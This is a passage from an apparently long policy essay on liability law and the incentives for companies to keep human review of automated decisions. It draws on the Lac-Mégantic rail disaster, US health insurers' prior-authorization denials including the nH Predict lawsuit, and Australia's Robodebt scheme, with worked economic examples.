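The injurer also takes on too much risky business. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. Similarly, MMA earned the freight charges on every trainload of oil, while most of the cost of a disaster in a town would fall on other people.

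Injurers who cannot pay for all the harm they might cause are less likely to take too little care under a negligence rule than under strict liability. Care only makes an injurer less likely to have to pay under strict liability, but an injurer who takes the required care under negligence owes nothing, so the same effort brings a much larger reward. Shavell shows that some injurers whose wealth is less than the harm they might cause therefore take efficient care under negligence, though they would take too little under strict liability. Poorer injurers ignore the standard and behave as they would under strict liability.

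Suppose that damages are the deployer's only loss in the earlier example, where a $2 review catches 80 percent of errors. At one serious error per million decisions, a strictly liable deployer keeps review only if it has at least $2.5 million to lose, or c/(p·d). If courts instead treat review as the required care, the threshold is $2 million, or c/p. Both thresholds are well below the $10 million of harm, but rise as the system makes fewer serious errors.

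| Serious errors per million decisions | Least the deployer must be able to lose, strict liability | Least the deployer must be able to lose, negligence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $0.5 million | $0.4 million |
| 1 | $2.5 million | $2 million |
| 0.5 | $5 million | $4 million |
| 0.25 | $10 million | $8 million |

Under either rule, a deployer with $3 million would keep review if the error rate were one per million but drop it if the rate were half that. Yet its finances would be the same in both cases, and at the lower rate the benefit of review to society would still be twice its cost.

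Negligence has only a modest advantage here because the reviewer is good. If the reviewer caught only 20 percent of errors, strict liability would preserve review only for a deployer that could lose the full $10 million, while the threshold under negligence would still be $2 million.

Ganuza and Gomez (2003), in *Optimal Negligence Rule under Limited Liability*, prove that courts can sometimes get more care from a poor injurer by requiring less. Take a deployer that can lose only $1 million, again at one error per million decisions. It ignores a requirement to spend $2 per decision on review, because going without review costs it an average of only $1. If courts instead accept a quicker check that costs $0.90 and catches half of the errors, the deployer complies, because $0.90 is less than $1. The check prevents an average of $5 of harm per decision, whereas the stricter standard would prevent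 none. However, the best standard then depends on how much each company owns, which a court may find awkward to justify to the victims.

### How much of MMA's carelessness the theory explains

The theory fits MMA's finances well, but it does not explain every failure at Nantes. By the Board's timings, setting 18 hand brakes rather than seven would have taken eight more minutes. If that time cost MMA C$10 and the company stood to lose only C$25 million, the extra brakes were worth setting as long as they reduced the chance of a disaster by at least one in 2.5 million each night. For society, which stood to lose at least C$460 million, the threshold was one in 46 million. The hand brakes supplied only a third of the necessary force and the rest depended on an old locomotive, so the danger was surely far greater than either figure, and the extra brakes were worth setting even for a company with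 little to lose.

MMA probably misjudged the risk, much as Knight did. Its parked trains had stayed in place at Nantes because engineers had always left a locomotive running, and neither the engineers nor their managers realized how much they relied on it. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada attributes the accident to weak training, supervision and safety culture, and to inadequate oversight by Transport Canada. It does not list MMA's limited insurance among the causes.

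MMA's limited assets more plausibly explain why it went without the more expensive precautions. A proper engine repair, better track and longer training cost a significant amount every year, and much of the benefit would have gone to people living near the line. This is conjecture, since a railway may also skimp on maintenance simply because it is short of cash. Such a company is doubly unlikely to take enough care, because it can't easily afford precautions and can't pay for the harm if it goes without them.

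### Spending on care and moving assets out of reach

Shavell assumed that care takes effort rather than money. If it takes money, an injurer with limited assets can spend too much on it, a result that T. Randolph Beard published in 1990. Miceli and Segerson (2002) explain why in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*. A company with assets A that spends x on care has only A − x left for victims to collect, so it minimizes x + p(x)(A − x), where p(x) is the probability of an accident. The company would lose any dollar it kept if an accident happened, so spending that dollar on care costs it only 1 − p(x) on average. If the probability of an accident is 20 percent, a dollar of care costs the company 80 cents, and a company that can pay for most of the harm may spend more on care than is best for society.

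The discount is trivial for rare disasters. If the chance of an accident is one in a million, the discount is a ten-thousandth of a cent per dollar, far too little to offset the effect of limited assets. Beard's result is a reason not to assume that every poor company is careless, but it gives little reason to expect care against the severe, unlikely errors that the stakes argument is about.

It also complicates the comparison of legal rules. Miceli and Segerson still find that negligence produces efficient care over a wider range of wealth than strict liability does, but *On the Judgment Proof Problem* reports more care under strict liability when care costs money. The two findings need not conflict, since more care is not always more efficient.

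The analysis so far treats the company's assets as fixed, but owners can reduce them. *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2008) describes New York taxi owners in the 1990s, whose most valuable asset was the medallion, a license worth about $275,000. Many owners borrowed so heavily against their medallions that an injured pedestrian who won in court could collect little. Owners of large fleets also split them into companies with two or three medallions each. After a spill in the Gulf of Mexico, the French oil company Elf Aquitaine gave up ownership of its oil before ships carried it to American refineries.

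In Che and Spier's main example, the effect of debt depends on how much the owner can borrow. An owner needs $300 for a medallion, which will bring in another $200. An accident would do $1,000 of harm. The owner can cut the chance of an accident from 20 to 10 percent with an effort that costs $18, which reduces the expected harm by $100.

If the $300 loan is secured, the lender takes the medallion after an accident and the victim gets the $200. The lender runs no risk, so it charges no interest. The owner has $200 to lose, so care saves the owner $20 on average, more than the $18 it costs. If the victim comes ahead of the lender, the lender may lose everything and charges about 11 percent interest. The owner then has only $167 to lose, so care saves $16.70, less than it costs, and the owner does not take it. A secured loan of this size therefore takes money from the victim but makes an accident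 less likely.

An owner who borrows more by also pledging the $200 of future income, and spends the cash at once, has nothing left to lose and takes no care. Che and Spier would therefore protect secured lenders only up to a limit, $300 in this example, and rank any further debt behind the victims' claims. The owner could still get the cheap loan that encourages care, but would have no reason to borrow more.

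A small railway that carries oil can be judgment-proof without planning to be. But a larger company that deploys a risky AI system could protect itself in the same way by putting the system in a subsidiary with few assets. The parent company's size would then be a poor guide to who pays for an error.

### Crew rules, larger insurance and a levy on oil

Canada's first response was to restore the safeguard. Within three weeks of the accident, Transport Canada prohibited trains with loaded tank cars of dangerous goods from running with fewer than two qualified people, and in December 2013 a permanent rule set the same minimum for freight trains. MMA also stopped using one-person crews. Such a rule works even if the company has no assets, provided that someone enforces it. But it does not make the company pay for the harm that remains, so it does little to discourage the company from running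 too much risky traffic.

The emergency order had also banned leaving such trains unattended on a main track, which is much closer to what went wrong at Nantes. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada noted in 2014 that this ban did not appear in the later rule changes. The crew requirement had become permanent first, although the Board could not establish that it was connected with the accident.

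American regulators have changed their position on crew size more than once. The Federal Railroad Administration proposed a minimum crew of two in 2016, withdrew the proposal in 2019 because it thought the safety evidence was too weak, and issued a rule in April 2024 that required two people on most trains, with exceptions that include some small railroads. Rail companies challenged the 2024 rule in court.

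Canada also changed who pays for accidents. The Safe and Accountable Rail Act of 2015 set minimum liability insurance from C$25 million to C$1 billion, depending on the type and amount of dangerous goods a railway carries. Tying the minimum to the cargo deals with the gap at MMA, whose cover stayed the same as its oil traffic grew. For accidents with crude oil, the railway is liable up to its required level of insurance whether or not it was negligent. But the middle levels of insurance are still low compared with the harm at Lac-Mégantic. A policy of C$250 million would have covered a little more than half of the settlement fund.

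Insurance makes railways more careful only if the insurer can tell careful railways from careless ones. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, applies the same condition to compulsory insurance. An insurer can inspect track fairly easily, but it would have had more trouble finding out that MMA's engineers were testing their hand brakes incorrectly, since MMA's own managers didn't know.

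The 2015 law created a compensation fund for losses above the railway's insurance. Oil shippers pay for it through a levy, initially C$1.65 per tonne of crude, which would have come to roughly C$10,000 for a train like MMA's. Shippers therefore pay more of the cost of oil accidents, and victims no longer have to rely on a bankruptcy trustee to persuade two dozen companies to contribute. But the rate is the same whichever railway carries the oil, so a shipper doesn't reduce the levy by choosing a safer railway.

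## US health insurers: damages limited to the benefit withheld

MMA could not pay for the harm it caused, but a company with plenty of money can also owe little if the law limits what its victims may recover. American health insurers have this protection when they cover people through an employer. If an insurer wrongly refuses to pay for a treatment and the patient becomes much sicker, the patient can generally recover the price of the treatment but not compensation for the illness. The limit applies even to an insurer as large as UnitedHealthcare, whose parent company, UnitedHealth Group, earned about $32 billion from operations in 2023, according to its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026).

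Many of these errors happen in prior authorization, in which an insurer decides in advance whether to pay for care. Software can do much of this work. Human review then means a clinician checks a refusal before it reaches the patient.

### How federal law limits the patient's claim

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) governs the health plans of most private employers. It lists the lawsuits plan members can bring, and the main one is a claim for benefits due under the plan. According to a summary of the case law by the legal publisher Mondaq, members can recover only the denied benefits through this claim, not consequential damages, which compensate for harm caused by the denial. State law often allows more damages, so patients tried to sue under state law instead.

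Everate Dedeaux, a Mississippi worker, sued his insurer, Pilot Life, after it repeatedly stopped and restarted his disability payments. He sought the unpaid benefits, $250,000 for distress and other incidental harm, and $500,000 in punitive damages. In *Pilot Life v. Dedeaux* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that ERISA, a federal law, preempted, or displaced, his state claims. It held that Congress had meant ERISA's remedies to be exclusive. The Court said those remedies reflected a "careful balancing" of fair claims handling against the public interest in encouraging employers to set up benefit plans.

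Texas later passed a law making health insurers liable for failing to use ordinary care in treatment decisions. Juan Davila sued under it after Aetna refused to pay for Vioxx, the arthritis drug his doctor had prescribed. According to Conway, he took another drug instead and had a severe reaction that put him in the hospital. In *Aetna Health Inc. v. Davila*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2004) held that ERISA preempts any state claim that "duplicates, supplements, or supplants" its own remedies. The Court pointed out that Davila could have bought the drug himself and claimed the money back, or asked a judge to order coverage. Those options are less useful to a patient who urgently needs a $200,000 operation than to one who needs a month of pills.

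Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg (2004) agreed with the result but called for "fresh consideration" of whether another part of ERISA, which allows "equitable" relief, could cover consequential damages. She cited one judge who had called the gap in remedies a "gaping wound" and another who had called the situation "plainly untenable." Some courts have since awarded money under that part of the law, but they disagree about its scope, and damages are still generally limited to the benefit withheld.

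This cap rises with the price of the treatment, not with the harm caused by refusing it. An insurer that wrongly refuses a $500 scan owes about $500, whether the scan would have found nothing or an early cancer.

### Other remedies, and the argument about plan costs

Patients can also appeal a refusal to the plan, and most plans must then offer a review by an independent outside expert whose decision binds the insurer. A court can order the plan to cover future treatment and pay the patient's legal fees. ERISA also allows an ordinary malpractice suit against the treating doctor. These remedies help if they produce the treatment in time, but the insurer still does not pay for the harm if they come too late.

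Defenders of the limit argue that it protects coverage. ERISA does not require an employer to offer a health plan. If juries could award large, unpredictable sums, premiums would rise, and some employers would cut benefits or stop offering them. Employers with staff in many states would also face different liability rules in each. An insurer afraid of a huge award might approve expensive care that does no good, and everyone who pays premiums would pay for it.

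The argument has some force, since a worker who loses coverage is worse off than one who has coverage with weak remedies. It was probably stronger before the Affordable Care Act of 2010, which penalizes large employers that do not offer coverage. But patients already bear the harm from wrongful refusals, so damages would not be a new cost. Making insurers liable would move that cost into premiums, where an insurer could reduce it by making fewer mistakes. A more moderate reform could cap damages at a level employers can afford. Under the present rule, an insurer owes the same for a harmless refusal as for a fatal one, which is difficult to justify by plan costs alone.

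### When an error makes money

Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses a $20,000 treatment, and the patient suffers another $300,000 of harm as a result. Only one in 100 such patients successfully challenges the refusal, and that patient recovers $20,000. For each wrongful refusal, the insurer saves $20,000 and pays out $200 on average, so it gains $19,800. If courts also made it pay $50,000 in legal fees for each successful challenge, it would still gain $19,300.

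In the decision rule, H is $300,000 and L is minus $19,800. H excludes the $20,000 benefit because the insurer keeps what the patient loses. If 5 percent of refusals are wrong and a reviewer catches 80 percent of those, review is worth $12,000 per refusal to society but minus $792 to the insurer, which would lose money on review even if the reviewer worked for free.

In the two-dollar review example, errors cost the deployer too little, but a high error rate still gave it a reason to keep review. When errors are profitable, a higher error rate makes the deployer less willing to pay for review. If 10 percent of refusals were wrong, the private value of review would fall to minus $1,584. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that error-prone AI will not make business sense therefore fails for errors that mostly favor the deployer. The insurer does have a reason to check approvals, because wrongful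 approvals cost it money. If it considered only its own finances, it might keep human review for approvals and automate refusals.

The remedy is also different. The table shows the insurer's average gain or loss from a wrongful refusal under two rules, ignoring legal fees.

| Wrongful refusals successfully challenged | Patient recovers the benefit only | Patient recovers the benefit and the further harm |
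|---|---|---|
| 1% | Gains $19,800 | Gains $16,800 |
| 6.25% | Gains $18,750 | Breaks even |
| 10% | Gains $18,000 | Loses $12,000 |
| 50% | Gains $10,000 | Loses $140,000 |
| 100% | Breaks even | Loses $300,000 |

If patients can recover only the benefit, the insurer never loses money by refusing it, even if every patient sues and wins. But if patients challenge only one wrongful refusal in 100, even an insurer liable for the whole harm makes $16,800 from the error.

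Real insurers gain less than this. An untreated patient may later need hospital care that the same insurer must cover, and if the expected cost of that care is $20,000, the insurer gains nothing. Employers may switch to another insurer if their staff complain. Federal law also requires insurers to spend at least 80 or 85 percent of premiums on care and quality improvement and to refund any shortfall, so an insurer near that minimum keeps less of what it saves.

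At many large companies, the employer pays for the care and the insurer only administers the plan. Refusing a claim then saves the employer's money, and the administrator may have an interest in approving it. In October 2026, Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren and four other employers sued UnitedHealth, alleging that it had improperly approved claims (Emerson, 2026, *Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren among large employers suing UnitedHealth*). These are only allegations, but they are a reason not to assume that whoever processes a claim always profits from refusing it.

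### Appeals in Medicare Advantage

The best data on refusals come from Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers cover people who would otherwise use Medicare, the federal health program mainly for those over 65. ERISA's limit on damages does not apply to Medicare Advantage, which has its own appeals process and preemption rule. But the financial incentive is similar. The government pays the insurer a set amount for each member, so the insurer generally benefits if it spends less on care.

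In January 2026, the health-policy organization KFF published *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. KFF found that insurers denied 4.1 million requests, or 7.7 percent, in whole or in part. Patients and their doctors appealed only 11.5 percent of the denials, up from 7.5 percent in 2019, but 80.7 percent of the 2024 appeals succeeded at least partly. The insurers Centene and CVS Health reversed more than 90 percent of the denials that patients appealed, according to the news site California Insider.

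Insurers therefore reversed about nine of every 100 denials. This does not show how many of the other 91 were wrong. People presumably appeal the denials that look most mistaken, and an insurer may reverse a denial because a doctor has sent in missing paperwork. If, for illustration, every reversal corrected an error and unappealed denials were wrong half as often as appealed ones, insurers would have corrected only about one in five wrongful denials and left about 1.5 million in place. That rate is much higher than the one in 100 in the example, but still far too low to make errors expensive.

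A high denial rate does not prove a profit motive. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs, denied 22.9 percent of the prior authorization requests it received in 2024. But it requires prior authorization for only a few services, so it issued fewer than 150,000 denials.

An average denial rate can also hide large differences between types of care. *Refusal of Recovery*, an October 2024 report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, examined post-acute care, the nursing and rehabilitation that patients need after leaving the hospital. It drew on more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which together cover nearly 60 percent of Medicare Advantage members, according to RISE's *Medicare Advantage prior authorization investigation*. The report found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care rose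 from 10.9 percent in 2020 to 16.3 percent in 2021 and 22.7 percent in 2022. In 2022, UnitedHealthcare and CVS denied post-acute care about three times as often as they denied requests in general, and Humana more than 16 times as often.

The staff concluded that the insurers were targeting a costly area of medicine to increase profits. UnitedHealthcare replied that the report mischaracterized its practices and ignored Medicare's criteria, which call for closer scrutiny of post-acute care. Humana and CVS also rejected the findings. Axios (2024) reports that the increase at UnitedHealthcare came while the company was automating its process, but timing alone cannot show that automation caused it. Insurers also relaxed many prior-authorization rules early in the pandemic, so 2020 may be an unusually low starting point.

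### The lawsuit over nH Predict

The best-known dispute about automated refusals concerns nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. It estimates how much post-acute care a patient will need by comparing them with similar past patients. Wendell Potter, a former insurance executive who now campaigns against the industry's practices, puts the tool's database at about six million patients in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (2026).

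The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. According to Potter, Lokken's family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died. The plaintiffs sued in November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of physicians and threatened to fire employees who departed from the tool's estimates. Potter also cites internal documents that set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1 percent of the length the tool projected.

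The complaint claims that patients who appealed such denials won about 90 percent of the time, but that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. Potter explains that the "90 percent error rate" often attributed to nH Predict comes from this claim. The figure covers only the denials that patients challenged, so it is a poor estimate of the tool's overall error rate. If both figures are right, UnitedHealth had to reverse fewer than one in 500 of these denials.

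UnitedHealth denies these allegations. In 2023 a spokesman said the tool "is not used to make coverage determinations" and only helps the company tell families and caregivers what care a patient may need (Wisconsin Law Journal, 2025). In its latest answer, from September 2026, UnitedHealth Group again denies the claims about the tool and disputes that the reversal rates apply to its own denials. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

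A federal judge let part of the case go ahead in February 2025. Medicare patients must normally complete four levels of appeal before they can sue. None of the plaintiffs had done so, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) excused them. They alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal and paid the few claims that got near the last level, which would have kept almost everyone from reaching a court. The judge had to assume at this stage that their allegations were true.

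He then dismissed five of the seven claims because the Medicare Act preempts them. These included claims that UnitedHealth had acted in bad faith and had broken state laws on fair claims handling. A court deciding them would have to judge whether the denials were reasonable, and federal rules already govern how insurers make coverage decisions. The two surviving claims rest on the insurance contract, in which UnitedHealth told members that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make decisions about their care. A court can compare that promise with what UnitedHealth did without setting its own standard.

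This makes the surviving claims a rather fragile source of incentives. They depend on wording that UnitedHealth chose, and an insurer that promised less would be less exposed to them. They also may not lead to payment for the medical harm. The Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) describes two measures of damages: the amount by which members overpaid for plans that used nH Predict, and compensation for breach of the coverage terms. Partial premium refunds could add up to a large sum across many members, but they would not depend on how badly any patient was hurt.

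The promise about clinicians has also given the plaintiffs access to internal records. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over records on whether the company designed the tool to override doctors' judgment, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. *AI in insurance coverage decisions* (Chipman and Graham, 2026) explains that the court allowed this because the case depends on whether the insurer kept its contractual promises.

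On September 1, 2026, the magistrate judge let UnitedHealth add another defense, the filed-rate doctrine, which can bar damages that would in effect change a regulator-approved price. The court's *Minute Entry* (2026) also gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to name their experts and asked both sides to propose changes to other deadlines. No class had yet been certified. Under the earlier *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs must ask for certification by December 31, 2026, and the case should be ready for trial in December 2027, but both dates may have changed. A trial on that schedule would begin more than five years after Lokken's injury. Humana faces a similar suit in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky, whose *Scheduling Order* (2025) has arguments over class certification running until late December 2026.

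### Laws that require a clinician to decide

Legislators can also require human review regardless of the insurer's financial incentives. California's SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to deny, delay or change care on the ground that it is not medically necessary. Insurers may still use AI, but the tool must account for the patient's own medical history and circumstances and cannot rely only on group data.

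State laws like this leave large gaps. ERISA lets states regulate insurance companies but generally keeps them from regulating plans that employers fund themselves, and the Medicare Act preempts most state rules for Medicare Advantage. In the employer plans that SB 1120 does cover, California can require that a physician make the decision, but ERISA will probably still limit the damages a patient can recover if a violation harms them. As a result, the state's regulators have to do most of the enforcement.

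Medicare Advantage has a similar federal requirement. Before an insurer denies care as medically unnecessary, a physician or other health professional with suitable expertise must review the decision. The insurer must consider the patient's medical history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes. In 2024 Medicare's administrators added that an algorithm may assist with these decisions, but that the insurer must base them on the individual patient's circumstances rather than on a larger set of data.

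It is unclear how much these laws have changed. A federal requirement for professional review was already in force when UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for Lokken's care. The plaintiffs say the company followed an algorithm despite this requirement, while UnitedHealth says clinicians made the decisions. Stricter Medicare rules on coverage decisions took effect in 2024, but the overall denial rate rose from about 6.4 percent in 2023 to 7.7 percent in 2024, and the share of appeals that succeeded barely changed. These totals cover every kind of care, so they could hide an improvement in post-acute care, and the rate might have risen further without the rules. There is little evidence on whether SB 1120 has had an effect.

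As a side effect, the federal rules also led the judge in the Lokken case to dismiss most of the claims. Regulation replaced liability, so insurers' incentive to review carefully now depends largely on how well regulators enforce the rules.

An insurer that profits from wrongful denials also has a reason to comply as cheaply as it can. In the worked example, a careful reviewer costs the insurer $842 per refusal, made up of $50 for the review and $792 in lost expected savings. A reviewer who approves every refusal without reading the file costs a few cents. According to Potter, a lawsuit against another insurer, Cigna, alleges that its doctors used a system called PxDx to deny claims in batches, at about one per second. If that is true, a doctor signed each denial but could not have examined it. Cigna says that the system speeds up payment for routine tests and that it reviews these claims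 only after patients have had the care.

Regulators therefore need evidence of how reviewers work as well as whether they exist. According to the managed-care journal AJMC, the Senate staff recommended audits of insurers whose denial rates rise sharply, data for each type of service, and limits on the influence of predictive tools over human reviewers. Since January 2026 insurers have had to give specific reasons for each denial, and they must now publish their denial, appeal and reversal rates every year. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* notes that, for Medicare Advantage, these rates largely repeat what insurers already reported.

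Audits that insurers commission themselves may leave out the most important question. In November 2026 UnitedHealth released a review of how it develops its medical policies, the criteria that inform approvals and denials. The review found minor problems but did not examine how the company applies those criteria to patients (Pifer Parduhn 2026, *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials*).

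## Australia's Robodebt: errors spread over hundreds of thousands of people

Few patients appeal when an insurer refuses an expensive treatment, and people have even less reason to fight over a smaller sum. Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used an unlawful calculation to demand welfare money back from about 433,000 people. The average demand was about A$4,000. The scheme, known as Robodebt, used simple arithmetic, not machine learning, but it removed most human review. Staff had previously checked each case before the government claimed a debt.

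The main account is the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry that revealed thousands of government documents. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, a post on the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023), reprints much of the report's overview.

### The check that averaging replaced

Australian income support depends on what a person earns each fortnight. For years, the Department of Human Services had compared the earnings people declared with the annual income their employers reported to the tax office. A discrepancy did not prove an overpayment, so compliance officers investigated before the department claimed any debt. They reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the person and, if that did not settle the matter, asked the employer for the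 dates of the earnings. Parliament of Australia's *Data matching* also describes this last step.

Under Robodebt, the department told people to go online and explain the discrepancy. If someone did not reply, could not explain it or only confirmed the employer's figure, the system spread that figure evenly across the employment period the employer had reported, which was often the whole year.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year. Averaged over 26 fortnights, this is A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have earned income while unemployed. The government demands some of her benefits back, even though she declared everything correctly. Averaging is accurate only for people who earn about the same amount all year, and many people who need benefits for part of the year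 do not.

The scheme also made recipients disprove the debt. They lacked an officer's legal powers to get pay records from employers, yet they had to document jobs from as long as five years earlier. The department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months, and some of their employers had gone out of business. Those who failed to disprove the debt could face a 10 percent penalty. In trials in 2015, only about 40 percent of people made contact, and some letters went to addresses that were years out of date. The department therefore saved staff time partly by moving work to recipients, who were worse placed to do it.

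The government's May 2015 budget expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The Robodebt proposal forecast gross savings of A$1.1 billion from 866,857 reviews, or about A$1,270 per review. These figures count money recovered from recipients, not wages saved, but the department could not have reached them if officers had checked every file. Officers had previously reviewed 20,000 cases a year, and at that rate the reviews would have taken 43 years. The Royal Commission found that the predicted savings depended on conducting most reviews entirely online, with as little human involvement as possible. Staff chose to leave the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters. From September 2016 the system sent 20,000 notices a week. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to claim debts from 99,404 people, 76 percent of those it had dealt with.

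Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to cabinet did not mention averaging and wrongly said that the method of assessing income would not change.

### How long the costs took to return

The government claimed at least A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts and collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 people, according to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the judgment that approved the latest settlement. The amount collected averages almost A$2,000 per person. Some of these people did owe money, and when the department recalculated their debts properly, a number of them owed as much as it had taken or more.

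The scheme ended in November 2019, the same month a class action began. The government announced on May 29, 2020 that it would refund what it had collected, and it later reduced the outstanding debts to zero, as the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Services Australia's Income Compliance Report* records. In November 2020 it settled the class action by agreeing to pay another A$112 million, which a timeline in The Conversation describes as interest. Eligible people received their shares in 2022. Divided among everyone who had paid, the A$112 million would be less than A$300 each.

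Two members of the class tried to reopen the settlement in September 2024, using evidence from the Royal Commission. A year later the government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more, including A$475 million in compensation. The court approved the deal in June 2026. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments are expected to go out between October 2026 and March 2027, and the first individually assessed payments in mid-2028. Someone who paid a false debt in 2016 could therefore wait 12 years for full compensation.

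The refunds began about five years after the 2015 budget, so almost all the cost came after the period for which the government had counted the savings. The transcript of *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra* gives the Royal Commission's 2023 estimate that the scheme had cost A$971 million to set up, run and unwind, and had saved A$406 million, a net loss of A$565 million. The second settlement could roughly double that loss. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost at more than A$2.4 billion, but that apparently includes refunded and canceled debts, which were never the government's money.

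### Why many small harms create little pressure

The stakes argument is about decisions in which one error is extremely harmful. No single Robodebt letter looked like such a decision, although the errors together did great harm and some individuals were harmed severely. The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who took their own lives after becoming caught up in the scheme. But most people faced a loss of a few thousand dollars, and it is hard to make a deployer pay for losses of that size.

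A person who might recover A$2,000 has little reason to spend A$5,000 on a lawyer. Many people also did not know that their debt was wrong. The notices did not explain the calculation, and some people first heard of the debt from a collector. Others suspected a mistake but no longer had the payslips to prove it.

A tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging as a basis for debts, but each decision helped only the person who had appealed. The government kept using averaging, and hundreds of thousands of other people continued to receive demands. The Royal Commission recommended that the tribunal's successor publish important decisions of this kind and that the agency bring them to the attention of senior officials.

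Let q be the share of the harm for which victims claim and receive payment. If damages are the deployer's only loss, its expected payment for an error falls from H to q·H. Under the decision rule, review is then worth its price to the deployer only if c ≤ p·d·q·H.

*Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan) analyzes this problem for injurers who may never be brought to court. Such an injurer minimizes x + a·l(x), where x is its spending on care, l(x) is the expected harm and a is the chance that it has to pay. It spends steadily less on care as a falls toward zero. A low chance of paying can have the same effect as a cap, as in the two-dollar review example, but it weakens the incentive to prevent errors of every size, while a cap matters only for errors that cost more than the cap. The two effects also multiply, so a deployer that can lose at most $1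 million and has to pay only one time in 20 expects to pay at most $50,000.

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan also qualify the advantage of negligence over strict liability. In the same example, at one error per million decisions, strict liability preserves review only if q is at least 25 percent, while a simple negligence rule lowers the threshold to 20 percent. But a careless deployer can often avoid paying for harm that would have happened anyway. If it owes damages only for errors that a reviewer would have caught, it gains less by complying, and the threshold returns to 25 percent.

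### Multiplying damages

Economists usually propose making the injurers who are caught pay extra. If victims recover for only a fraction q of the harm, setting damages at 1/q times the harm makes the expected payment equal to the full harm. For example, if one victim in 20 recovers, each award has to be 20 times that victim's harm.

The arithmetic is a little different when the deployer keeps the victim's money. Suppose that one demand in five is wrong, and that each wrong demand costs its victim A$3,000, of which A$2,000 is paid to the agency and A$1,000 is distress and lost time. Having an officer check a demand costs A$100 and catches 80 percent of wrong demands. Before that cost is subtracted, each check is worth an average of A$160 to society, since the A$2,000 only changes hands.

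| Share of victims' losses paid | Agency's average result per wrong demand | Value of the check to the agency | Award needed to correct the incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Loses A$1,000 | A$160 | A$3,000 |
| 50% | Gains A$500 | −A$80 | A$6,000 |
| 25% | Gains A$1,250 | −A$200 | A$12,000 |
| 5% | Gains A$1,850 | −A$296 | A$60,000 |

The multiple has to apply to the whole A$3,000. If a court awarded 20 times the A$1,000 but refunded the A$2,000 only once, an agency that paid one victim in 20 would still gain an average of A$900 from each wrong demand.

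A multiplier works best when the reason claims are rare is that victims do not discover the error or cannot prove it. If victims do not sue because it costs too much, larger awards will lead more of them to sue. Someone with an 80 percent chance of winning and A$5,000 in legal costs will sue for anything above A$6,250, just over twice the A$3,000 loss. If half of all victims then recovered and courts still awarded A$60,000 each, the agency would pay ten times the harm. It would have reason to check far too much, or to stop collecting debts that people really owed. Courts would have to predict how many people will claim once awards are larger, which is much harder than counting past claims, so where cost is the obstacle, it is simpler to make claims cheaper.

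### Class actions and automatic refunds

A class action tries many similar claims together. In Australia, the result binds every member of the class who does not opt out (Federal Court of Australia, *Notice of Proposed Settlement*, 2025), so victims can benefit from a case that they did not start and may not have heard of. They also share the cost. The second settlement allows A$13.5 million for legal fees, which is far more than any one victim could have spent but only about A$108 for each of the roughly 125,000 people who registered.

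A litigation funder, Omni Bridgeway, took on financial risk by helping to pay for the attempt to reopen the first settlement. Justice Beach accepted that the case might not have gone ahead without its money, and that another funder was unlikely to have taken its place. Omni Bridgeway had committed about A$5.9 million by May 2026 and asked for A$71.25 million. The judge allowed it A$35 million, which comes out of the victims' compensation. A smaller payment would leave the victims with more money, but it could make funders less willing to back the next case.

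Class members also need evidence. Their lawyers settled the first case without documents that later emerged at the Royal Commission. Those documents supported the much more serious claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. Compensation in the second settlement was more than four times that in the first. The government did not admit liability and no court has ruled on the claim, but the inquiry clearly strengthened the victims' position.

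Not everyone in a class action gets paid. People had to register for the second settlement, and only about 34.4 percent did. The judge considered this rate neither impressive nor alarming. The case was famous, but many class members probably struggle with any official procedure. One objector argued that vulnerable people would not realize they had to register, since the first settlement had not required it. Any compensation left over goes back to the government.

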